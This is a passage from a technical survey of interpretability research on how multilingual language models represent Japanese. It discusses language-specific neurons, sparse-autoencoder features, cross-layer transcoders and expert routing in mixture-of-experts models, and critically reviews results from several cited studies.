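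Tezuka and Inoue treat the shared space as English, but the target in their formula for Type-1 neurons is the midpoint between the English centroid and the other language's centroid. Dutch and Italian lie close to English, so their midpoints are nearly the same. The Japanese midpoint is further away, so Japanese Type-1 neurons have a somewhat different target from the start.

### Only Japanese has a distinctive way in

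Tezuka and Inoue then asked whether transfer neurons are also language-specific. They used the correlation ratio, which is the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that depends on whether a sentence is in the language in question. A value of 0 means that the neuron's average is the same either way, and 1 means that language determines its activation completely. The averages for LLaMA3-8B are:

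| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (towards the shared space) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Type-2 (back to the language) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Type-2 neurons are language-specific to some extent for all four languages, but Type-1 neurons are language-specific only for Japanese. The same pattern appears in Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse-8B, with Type-1 values of 0.17 and 0.19 for Japanese and no more than 0.06 for any other language. This is some of the clearest evidence that models process Japanese input differently from input in other languages.

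Tezuka and Inoue attribute the higher value for Japanese to its large distance from English in the early layers. But this doesn't explain why Korean, which also starts far from English in their plots, has a value of only 0.05. Korean grammar is similar to Japanese grammar, so grammar alone can't be the reason.

The choice of languages may partly explain this result. The comparison includes English, Dutch, Italian, Korean and Japanese, but not Chinese. A neuron that responds to Chinese characters would look specific to Japanese because no other language in the set uses them. Japanese and Chinese share many neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, so adding Chinese could lower the Japanese value considerably. The distant midpoint could also contribute by favouring neurons that act mainly on Japanese.

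Tezuka and Inoue also measured the Jaccard overlap between the languages' transfer neurons. With 1,000 neurons in each set, an overlap of 0.51 means that two sets share about 675 neurons.

| Pair (LLaMA3-8B) | Type-1 | Type-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch–Italian | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Japanese–Korean | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Italian–Korean | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Dutch–Korean | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Japanese–Italian | 0.41 | 0.26 |
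| Japanese–Dutch | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Among Type-1 neurons, Korean shares as many with Italian as with Japanese. Japanese differs most from the other languages, although even Japanese and Dutch share about 560 of their 1,000 neurons. Among Type-2 neurons, Japanese shares more with Korean than with the European languages. Shared characters can't explain this, since Korean text rarely contains Chinese characters. Similar grammar could explain it, but so could the other two languages both being European and close to English.

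### Do other languages' neurons affect Japanese?

Overlap counts treat every neuron as equally important. A more direct test switches off the transfer neurons of one language and measures how much the hidden states of another change. Tezuka and Inoue compared the average Japanese hidden state before and after the ablation, using cosine similarity, at layer 20 for Type-1 neurons and at the last layer for Type-2 neurons. A value of 1 would mean no change in direction. In Aya Expanse-8B, they found:

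| Neurons switched off | Type-1 | Type-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.885 | 0.699 |
| Korean | 0.890 | 0.936 |
| Italian | 0.891 | 0.947 |
| Dutch | 0.896 | 0.945 |

Switching off the Dutch Type-1 neurons disrupts Japanese almost as much as switching off the Japanese ones. Japanese therefore probably moves into the shared space mainly through neurons that all the languages use, with the Japanese-specific ones adding little. Among Type-2 neurons, switching off the Japanese set affects Japanese far more than switching off any other set. The same contrast appears in Mistral-7B. Japanese seems to have a mostly shared route into the middle layers and a much more separate route out.

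### The smaller drop in Japanese question answering

If a model has to bring Japanese into a shared space before it can answer a question, switching off the Type-1 neurons should make its answers worse. Tezuka and Inoue tested this on short factual questions that the model could answer reasonably well, with an F1 score above 0.5, where F1 measures the overlap in words or tokens between an answer and the correct one.

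| Change in F1 | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Aya Expanse-8B | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers changes the scores by at most 0.04, so the Type-1 neurons clearly matter. But the hypothesis predicts that Japanese, which starts further from the shared space, should lose more than Italian, and it loses much less.

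In another of their measurements, switching off the Type-1 neurons left English sentences hardly more similar to their Japanese translations than to unrelated Japanese sentences. For Dutch and Italian, some of that difference remained. The intervention therefore damages alignment with English more for Japanese than for Dutch and Italian, even though it harms the Japanese answers less. This would be expected if Japanese had a separate route that didn't depend on alignment with English.

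Results on a harder benchmark give little support to that idea. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning, the same ablation reduces Mistral-7B's Japanese score from 17.5% to 7.2%, a relative loss of 59%. Its French score falls from 24.6% to 14.8%, a relative loss of 40%. In Aya Expanse-8B, Japanese loses 36% of its score and French 26%. If Japanese had a robust alternative route, it should have lost less than French here too.

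After the ablation, LLaMA3-8B scores zero on MMLU-ProX in Japanese, Korean and French. It also produces gibberish in open-ended writing in every language tested. A model that can't write a coherent sentence will fail any test, whether or not it reasons in a shared space. Repeating the tests in English would help show whether these neurons support transfer between languages or are important to the model in general.

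The smaller drop on factual questions may come from the choice of questions. The test includes only questions with an F1 above 0.5, so the set differs by language. If the questions that LLaMA3-8B can answer in Japanese more often have short or easy answers, such as a number or a year, the model might still answer them correctly after more damage. The result does depend on the selection. With a cut-off of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the Japanese loss in LLaMA3-8B doubles to 0.30, while the Dutch loss stays at 0.41. A dedicated Japanese route remains possible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

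### Are the neurons the source of the ability?

Tang and colleagues conclude that a model's proficiency in a language comes mainly from a small set of language-specific neurons. The ablations support the weaker claim that a model needs these neurons to use the language normally. If the neurons were also the main source of proficiency, strengthening them should improve the model's Japanese.

Activating a model's Japanese neurons can make it answer in Japanese more often, but it mostly doesn't improve the quality of the output. When Tang and colleagues raised the Japanese neurons in Llama 2 70B to their average level on Japanese text, the share of Japanese questions answered in Japanese rose from 79% to 100%, while the quality rating rose only from 2.86 to 2.91. Kojima and colleagues set the Japanese neurons of Llama 2 7B to their typical values when the prompt had already asked for a Japanese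 translation, and the BLEU score fell from 24.3 to 19.7.

BLOOM is a more extreme case, because its documented training data doesn't include Japanese. Without a prompt, its 1.7-billion-parameter version never wrote Japanese, but it did so 97% of the time when Kojima and colleagues set its Japanese neurons to fixed values. On a translation task, the same intervention produced Japanese only 6% of the time, with a BLEU score of 0.1. Intervening on these neurons can therefore make the model write Japanese, but doesn't enable it to translate into Japanese.

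In *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sayambhu Sen and colleagues (2025) tested the claim through training. According to Tezuka and Inoue, the study found that fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons was not enough to improve performance on tasks in other languages. The neurons could still be important, because a model could need them to recognise or produce a language while storing most of its knowledge and reasoning ability elsewhere.

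Some of the answers that models gave without their Type-2 neurons fit this division. When Tezuka and Inoue switched off Aya Expanse-8B's Japanese Type-2 neurons and asked it in Japanese about the causes of climate change, it gave a relevant answer about fossil fuels and deforestation, but in Chinese. LLaMA3-8B responded to a Japanese request for an apology email with a suitable one in English. These are selected examples, and LLaMA3-8B often produced gibberish instead, but they show that a model can lose the ability to answer in Japanese and still process the meaning of a Japanese prompt.

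## Features shared between Japanese and other languages, found with sparse dictionaries

Searches for language-specific neurons treat each neuron as having one role, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Switching it off to test the model's Korean would also disturb its handling of the other three.

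Many researchers study features, which are directions in activation space that a second network extracts. In models trained on English and Japanese, some features respond to related meanings in both languages, while others respond only to Japanese. Most of this research leaves out Japanese, so it is still unclear whether Japanese has more features of its own than a language closer to English does.

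### From neurons to features

Neurons may respond to unrelated things because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a model with two neurons could represent dogs with the direction (1, 0), past tense with (−0.5, −0.87) and the particle *ga* with (−0.5, 0.87). The first neuron would then respond to all three concepts and the second to two of them, so *ga* would correspond to a direction rather than to a single neuron.

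A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions while the language model's own weights stay fixed. It turns a hidden state x into a longer list of numbers z, then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

z = ReLU( W_enc (x − b) )

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises this loss:

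L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z(i)|

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the hidden state, and the second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest activations.

In the two-neuron example, the rows of W_enc are the three directions and b = 0. Multiplying W_enc by the hidden state (−1, 1.74) gives −1 for dogs, −1 for past tense and 2 for *ga*. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so only *ga* is active, and 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) gives back the original hidden state.

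Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, note that a large dictionary can split one concept into several features, while a small one can merge different concepts. So a concept expressed in both English and Japanese could appear as one shared feature in a smaller dictionary and as separate English and Japanese features in a larger one.

### English, Japanese and bilingual features in LLM-jp

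*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about Japanese. It studies five LLM-jp models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. The training text contains 950 billion English tokens and 592 billion Japanese tokens, but fewer than a billion each of Korean and Chinese.

They trained separate TopK autoencoders for different layers, model sizes and stages of training, using equal amounts of English and Japanese Wikipedia text. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, with 32 active on any token. For each feature, they collected the tokens on which its activation exceeds 70% of its maximum. If more than 90% of those tokens come from Japanese text, the feature counts as Japanese. English features are defined the same way, and the rest count as mixed.

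A mixed feature could respond to one meaning in both languages or to unrelated words. To tell these apart, Inaba and colleagues group tokens with similar input vectors and compare two entropies:

monosemanticity = 1 − H(groups) / H(tokens)

Suppose 50% of a feature's activations are on *dog*, 40% on *cat* and 10% on *hat*. The entropy over tokens is 0.94. Grouping *dog* with *cat* reduces it to 0.33, so the score is 0.66. A feature that responds to only one token gets a score of 1 by definition.

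At layer 14 of the largest model, in the middle of the stack, the features go through three stages:

| Training tokens so far | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 billion | Mixed, with no clear meaning | Scattered pieces of English and Japanese text |
| 0.4 to 4 billion | Increasingly limited to one language | *give*, *gave* and *given*, or Japanese names of countries |
| Over 4 billion | Increasingly mixed again, now with related meanings | *assign* and 割り当て ("assignment") |

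Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model first learns the languages separately and then aligns them. The separate stage is short. Mixed features begin to return after 0.2% of the model's training on about 2 trillion tokens, although they are still relatively scarce at 2%.

In the finished model, the middle layers have many mixed features and high monosemanticity. The first layers also have many mixed features, but these often combine unrelated words, such as English *on* and 南極 ("Antarctica"). Inaba and colleagues note that the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, roughly three times the number of features. Some of the apparent sharing in the first layers may therefore come from fitting too many tokens into too few features.

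The last layers have fewer mixed features than the middle layers, and their features respond to longer stretches of text. For example, one responds to parts of Japanese addresses. This fits the earlier finding that many Japanese-specific neurons are close to the output.

Larger models develop more bilingual features in their middle layers. In the 150-million-parameter model, mixed features recover less in the last stage of training. Part of this difference could come from the method, because every model's dictionary is the same size. Smaller models have shorter hidden states, so their dictionaries are larger relative to those states and may split more concepts by language.

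These models can't show whether distance from English matters. A model trained on English and German might have just as many single-language features.

### Which features help an unfinished model?

Inaba and colleagues also tested how much each type of feature matters. They ran the same text through the finished 3.7-billion-parameter model and a version saved after 40 billion training tokens. From layer 14 of the finished model, they took the contribution of 5,000 features of one type, multiplied it by 0.1 and added it to the same layer of the unfinished model.

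| Features added | English perplexity | Japanese perplexity | English to Japanese (COMET) | Japanese to English (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Bilingual | 18.36 | 25.20 | 62.5 | 57.2 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction, and higher COMET scores mean better translation. Bilingual features improve prediction most in both languages. However, Japanese features alone give over three quarters of that improvement in Japanese (0.45 out of 0.58), so the single-language features also carry useful information.

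The experiment doesn't show which features the finished model depends on, since testing that would require removing features from it. Adding bilingual features may have helped most because the unfinished model had relatively few of them.

More Japanese training also changes how a model processes Japanese. Fukasawa (深澤, 2026), in *日本語追加学習は LLMの内部表現をロバストにするか* ("Does additional Japanese training make an LLM's internal representations robust?"), compared two versions of Gemma-2-2b, one with extra Japanese training. The two versions classified Japanese community posts equally well. The one with extra training had more category-specific features and was more robust to variant spellings, while the other relied more on features shared by several categories. The comparison concerns categories of Japanese text, so it doesn't measure sharing between Japanese and English.

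### Tracing a computation across layers

An autoencoder describes the hidden state at one layer, but not how the model computes it. A cross-layer transcoder instead learns to reproduce what the MLPs add to the residual stream. Let x(ℓ) be the input to the MLP at layer ℓ and m(k) the output of the MLP at layer k:

z(ℓ) = ReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) + b(ℓ) )

m̂(k) = Σ W_dec(ℓ→k) z(ℓ) + c(k), summed over all layers ℓ up to k

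A feature at layer 3 can contribute directly to the estimated MLP output at layer 3 and every later layer. The loss is the sum of the squared errors at all layers, plus one penalty for feature activity and another for features that never become active.

Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature affects later ones on a particular prompt. They keep the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed so that the direct effects can be added together. They also remove the weakest links.

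In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, but not Japanese. Four of the models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. Across these four, English makes up between 90% and 20% of the training text, and the other languages split the rest equally. The tokenizer and the transcoders were trained on balanced text in all five languages.

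Each feature gets an entropy score for how evenly its activity is spread across languages, much as LAPE scores neurons. A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In every 12-layer model, the average score is low in the early layers, rises in the middle and falls again near the output. A 12-layer model trained without English shows the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6.

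Shared middle layers therefore don't require English. Harrasse and colleagues call them a property of the architecture, but their four-layer models don't have them, so depth also matters.

High entropy doesn't guarantee shared meaning, as the incoherent mixed features from the start of LLM-jp's training show. The attribution graphs are better evidence because they group middle-layer features with related meanings across languages. But they also show that circuits for determiners, such as *the*, remain largely language-specific. Japanese has no articles, but its particles are also function words, so they would be a natural place to look for separate computations.

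Results for the early layers conflict. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* finds that shared features dominate the early layers of Gemma2-2b, using the same five languages. The dictionaries could explain part of the disagreement if early-layer features combine unrelated tokens, as they do in LLM-jp.

### A path around the shared middle

Harrasse and colleagues also found a few features in the last layers that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Setting these to zero and adding another language's late features made words in the new language rank much higher, although getting the exact word usually took further changes. In the attribution graphs, these late features connect directly to features in the early layers and to the original token vectors.

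The residual stream allows a direct link from early layers to late features. Suppose an early layer adds (3, 0) to the stream and the middle layers add (0, 2), where the first number represents language and the second represents meaning. The sum is (3, 2). A late feature that responds only to the first number can use the early layer's 3, which the middle layers haven't changed.

Information about the language can therefore bypass the shared computation, which would help explain why language probes stay accurate even in middle layers whose features are mostly shared.

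Such a path is a separate but narrow channel that carries the identity of the language, and French and German have one too. This result does not imply that the grammar or content of a Japanese sentence takes the same path.

The path may also be less direct than it appears in the graphs. If the MLPs in the middle layers strengthen the language signal, the transcoder can attribute their output to the early feature, because that feature can contribute to every later layer. Researchers could test this by changing the early signal while keeping the outputs of the middle MLPs fixed. If the late features responded just as they do when those outputs are free to change, the path would be direct.

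### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. One experiment used equivalent prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small".

In English, French and Chinese, features for smallness and for opposites activate features for largeness. Other features track the language of the prompt and help produce the word for "large" in that language.

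To test this, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the model itself:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the early features that track the language. The answer changed language but kept its meaning.

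Features taken from English also work in French and Chinese, which is strong evidence of a shared computation. But the synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal strength to take effect, and the task involves a single word and hardly any grammar. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 are active for all three prompts, and only 10 matter enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

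A broader test compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The increase was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages. These results and those from LLM-jp suggest that larger models share more features even between languages with different scripts.

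The shared features for largeness connect more directly to output words in English, while other languages rely more on extra features that produce the word in that language. The study doesn't include Japanese, but such an extra step would fit the strong effect of Japanese Type-2 neurons near the output of other models.

These examples are also successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

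### Shared grammar, found with a mostly English dictionary

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features that represent grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. They studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B using the 23 languages in Aya-23's training data, which includes Japanese. They could include Japanese in only some of the comparisons, because it has no grammatical gender and usually doesn't mark plurals.

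For each language and concept, researchers trained a probe on the hidden states at layer 16, then found the 32 features that most affected its prediction. Two languages share up to about 21 of their 32 features, a Jaccard overlap of 50%. One feature is among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

Removing every feature that matters in at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore depend on shared features, but the model itself may not. The definition of "shared" is also loose, since a feature that matters only in Spanish and Portuguese would count.

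The overlap may look larger than it is because the autoencoders were trained on mostly English text. They reconstruct other languages' hidden states well, but a concept specific to Japanese was unlikely to get its own feature. A dictionary trained on text balanced across languages might reveal more language-specific grammar.

Brinkmann and colleagues also changed one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other concepts. Turkish is a useful stand-in for Japanese because both languages put the verb last, use postpositions and place relative clauses before the noun. But unlike Japanese, Turkish uses the Latin alphabet and marks agreement on verbs. The experiment also didn't test word order or particles.

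### Sharing depends on the model and the measure

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, compared five models on grade-school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only problems that a model solved in all six languages, and counted how many of the 128 active features were the same in two languages.

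| Model | Active features in common | Problems solved in all six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 137 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 151 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 202 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 60 |

The ranges cover the layers tested in each model. In both Qwen models, sharing tends to increase with depth.

Llama's 4–6% and the shared grammar that Brinkmann and colleagues found in a larger Llama model come from different measures, so they may not conflict. Bogdanov and Huang compared tokens at the same distance from the end of each solution. The model wrote its solutions separately in each language, so those tokens often belong to different steps or parts of speech. The dictionaries for Llama and Phi were also learned from the fewest problems.

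Gemma's high figure is also questionable, because Bogdanov and Huang report that the model shares about 90% of its features even between different problems. One possible cause is that one dimension of Gemma3 4B's hidden states has a huge value. The dictionary was trained on rescaled hidden states, but the main tests used unscaled ones, so that dimension could have activated nearly the same features regardless of the text.

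They then tested whether shared features are interchangeable by swapping their values between languages and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They also trained a second type of dictionary, the geometry-invariant autoencoder, with an extra loss term that encourages similar features for the same problem in any language. With this dictionary, features looked more alike across languages at nearly every layer of every model. Swaps changed the probabilities less per feature at all 25 Qwen layers tested, but at none of the 16 Gemma layers. Features that look similar across languages therefore aren't always interchangeable.

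### Switching to Japanese with one feature

In *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 parallel sentences in six languages, including Japanese, through Llama 3.1 8B. For each language, they looked for features that were much more active in it than in the other five on average. They then added one feature's direction to the residual stream while the model translated English sentences into an unnamed "target language". For comparison, they also named the language in the prompt without changing any features.

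| Target language | Correct language: named in prompt | Correct language: feature added | BLEU: named in prompt | BLEU: feature added | Share of BLEU kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 100% | 97% | 37.60 | 18.31 | 49% |
| Spanish | 99% | 98% | 30.95 | 16.30 | 53% |
| French | 100% | 99% | 44.01 | 22.61 | 51% |
| Chinese | 81% | 74% | 16.62 | 8.67 | 52% |
| Japanese | 94% | 85% | 24.07 | 8.17 | 34% |

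One feature is enough to make the model write Japanese most of the time. But Japanese keeps only a third of its BLEU score, compared with about half for each of the other languages. The drop in correct-language output is too small to explain this.

Script alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Chinese keeps as much of its score as French. The need to reorder the sentence would be a better explanation, since Japanese is the only one of the five languages that regularly puts the verb last in main clauses. However, the test used only 100 sentences per language and didn't include Korean, and the Japanese feature may have been a poor choice.

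When the model had to answer questions about English passages, combining a feature with an explicit instruction worked better than using either alone. For Chinese, the share of answers in the correct language rose from 20% with the instruction alone to 96% with both. The test didn't include Japanese.

### Would another dictionary give the same answer?

Sparse dictionaries trained on the same data can contain different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same across runs. Features varied more between runs in TopK autoencoders than in those trained with a penalty on activity.

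This affects the LLM-jp results, which rely on a new TopK dictionary for each stage of training. A Japanese feature that disappears between two stages may be missing only because the second dictionary divided the activations differently. The proportions of English, Japanese and mixed features could still be stable, but checking this would take several dictionaries per stage. Better initialisation may also help. *MLPの重みを反映した Sparse Autoencoderの初期化手法の提案* ("A method for initialising sparse autoencoders that reflects MLP weights"; 菊谷, 北田 and 原, 2026) reports more stable results when training starts from the MLP's own output weights.

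Another objection is that autoencoders can find interpretable features even in models with random weights, because different tokens start out with different vectors. A dictionary could contain a feature for the token 設備 ("equipment") before the model has learned anything, and that feature would count as Japanese with a perfect monosemanticity score.

The objection is therefore serious for single-language features, some of which may only detect particular tokens. Rewriting Japanese in Latin letters would help identify which ones do. The objection is much weaker for bilingual features, because a model with random weights has not learned that *assign* and 割り当て are related. The earliest LLM-jp checkpoints support this distinction, since their mixed features respond to scattered tokens with no common meaning.

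Interventions partly avoid both problems. If adding a feature makes the model write Japanese, the feature's direction affects the output, even if another dictionary would have divided the activations differently. But this doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction as a single unit, especially when the intervention works only at several times the feature's usual strength.

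## Which experts mixture-of-experts models use for different languages

A mixture-of-experts model has built-in units that researchers can count directly, whereas the features in a sparse dictionary depend on how the dictionary is trained. The model's layers contain several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If Japanese had a channel in the sense of dedicated units, the router would send Japanese tokens to experts that English tokens rarely use.

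In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the most results on Japanese, Japanese depends on its own experts mainly in the late layers. But French and German depend on their own late-layer experts even more.

### How a router picks experts

The router has a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by a token's hidden state h gives each expert a score. In the version that Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, the router keeps the K highest scores and applies softmax to get the weights α:

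output = Σ α(i) · expert(i)(h), summed over the chosen experts

In the earlier toy model, *cat* is (3, 1), *neko* is (−3, 1) and *dog* is (3, −1), with language first and meaning second. Suppose a layer has four experts and the router picks two:

| Expert | Router row | Score for *cat* | Score for *neko* | Score for *dog* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| B | (−1, 0) | −3 | 3 | −3 |
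| C | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| D | (0, −4) | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Expert A is an English expert and B a Japanese one, while C and D respond to meaning in either language. *Cat* goes to C and A, *neko* (Japanese for "cat") to C and B, and *dog* to D and A. For each word, the higher-scoring expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the other 0.27.

*Cat* and *neko* use three experts between them and share one, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.33. Many studies compare the weights instead, using Jensen–Shannon divergence:

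JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here p and q are the two sets of weights and m is their average. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical routing and 1 for routing with no expert in common. For *cat* and *neko* it is 0.27, the share of the weight that goes to separate experts.

### Shared experts in the middle layers

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, examined four models: OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B. Phi has 16 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token, while Qwen3 has 128 and uses 8. The researchers averaged the router's weights over each sentence and measured how far these averages diverged between English sentences and their translations into 12 languages. They divided the divergence by a correction factor based on the entropy of the weights, because routers become more selective in later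 layers and this affects the divergence.

Expert routing for other languages differs from routing for English more in the first and last layers than in the middle. This pattern is clearest in Qwen3. Phi's first two layers are an exception, because the first sends every language to the same few experts. In OLMoE, which has little ability outside English, most languages don't follow the pattern, though French and Chinese do. Routing in the middle layers also differs more from English for languages in which a model has poor comprehension.

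Those 12 languages don't include Japanese, but Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report it separately in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*. They ran grade-school maths problems through Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured the Jaccard overlap between the experts that English and another language use most in each layer:

| Language | Early | Middle | Late |
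|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| German | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Japanese overlaps with English in expert use almost as much as German does in the early layers, but less than half as much in the late layers. Swahili overlaps far less at every depth, even though it uses the Latin alphabet and has the same basic word order as English, so distance from English doesn't fully explain the differences. A shortage of training text explains Swahili's low overlap better.

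The late gap also doesn't appear in Phi. Japanese overlap is 0.19 in the early layers, 0.30 in the middle layers and 0.22 in the late layers, where German overlap is only 0.11 and French 0.06. Phi has only 16 experts per layer, so a few changes in the ranking can move these values a lot.

The maths problems don't come in Korean, but in a separate test on factual questions, Korean has overlaps of 0.27, 0.39 and 0.12 with English in Qwen3. Russian's overlap with English is about the same on both tests, so the Korean and Japanese results can be roughly compared, and they are close in the middle and late layers. But Korean and Japanese could be equally far from English and still use different experts.

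Chen and colleagues compared languages with one another at the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Japanese groups with Simplified and Traditional Chinese, and shared characters are a likely reason, but the comparison again leaves out Korean. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) trained OLMoE further on seven languages, not including Japanese, and compared last-layer routing across these and seven related languages. The share of vocabulary tokens two languages have in common predicted similar routing better than grammar did, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.30 in absolute value.

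A model trained on a lot of Japanese text can develop experts for Japanese. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) trained models on Japanese, English and code, and found experts that specialise in each. Their training data didn't include a language closer to English than Japanese is, so their results can't show whether distance from English affects this specialisation.

### Steering Japanese towards the experts used in English

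If Japanese needed its own experts to solve maths problems, pushing it towards the ones that English uses should make its answers worse. Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts that the router picks much more often on English maths problems than on general English text. They then raised those experts' scores in the middle layers, or forced the router to pick them, while the model solved problems in other languages. They did the same with medical questions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

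| Model | Maths: Japanese | Maths: average of 10 languages | Medicine: Japanese | Medicine: average of 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.8 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +2.0 | +1.5 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

Japanese scores rose in four of the six tests, and by 0.8 points on average across all six, compared with about 1.4 points for all the languages. These changes are small, since 2 points on the maths test is five problems out of 250. English maths scores fell slightly in all three models, so the intervention doesn't simply make a model better at maths.

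The results give some support to the idea that Japanese can use the same middle-layer experts as English. They don't rule out separate Japanese experts, because the router still chose most of the experts for each token. Steering the router in layers just outside the middle ones lowered scores, which suggests that the routing differences there serve a purpose.

Chen and colleagues tried a similar method on Qwen3 with another set of maths problems. Steering towards experts associated with English left Japanese accuracy at 82.4%, while steering towards those associated with Chinese raised it to 83.2%. They attribute the difference to linguistic proximity. But German, which is much closer to English than to Chinese, shows the same pattern, with no change from English and a gain of 0.8 points from Chinese. All the scores are multiples of 0.8, so each gain probably comes from one more correct answer.

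### Switching off one language's experts

Chen and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3 depends on the experts it uses mainly for one language. For each language, they took the 15 most-used experts in a layer and called an expert exclusive if that language accounted for more than 40% of its use across ten languages, weighted equally. "Exclusive" is a strong word, since the other nine languages can together account for more than half of the expert's use. An expert used equally for Chinese, Japanese and Korean would count as shared, so the method would miss a channel common to all three.

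They masked a language's exclusive experts in five of the model's 48 layers at a time, either the first five, five in the middle or the last five. Masking gives an expert a score so low that the router picks another one. The table shows how masking a language's own experts affects maths accuracy and language consistency, which measures whether the model writes in the intended language. All values are percentages.

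| Language | Accuracy: no masking | Accuracy: early masked | Accuracy: middle masked | Consistency: no masking | Consistency: late masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 50.8 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 90.8 | 85.6 |

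Masking the early Japanese experts lowers the Japanese score by 2.8 points, and masking the early Spanish experts lowers it by the same amount, so there is little sign that the model needs dedicated experts to process Japanese input. This contrasts with the dense models in which neurons near the input were more language-specific for Japanese than for Korean, Dutch or Italian. Bengali and Swahili depend heavily on their early experts, which again suggests that limited training text matters more than linguistic distance.

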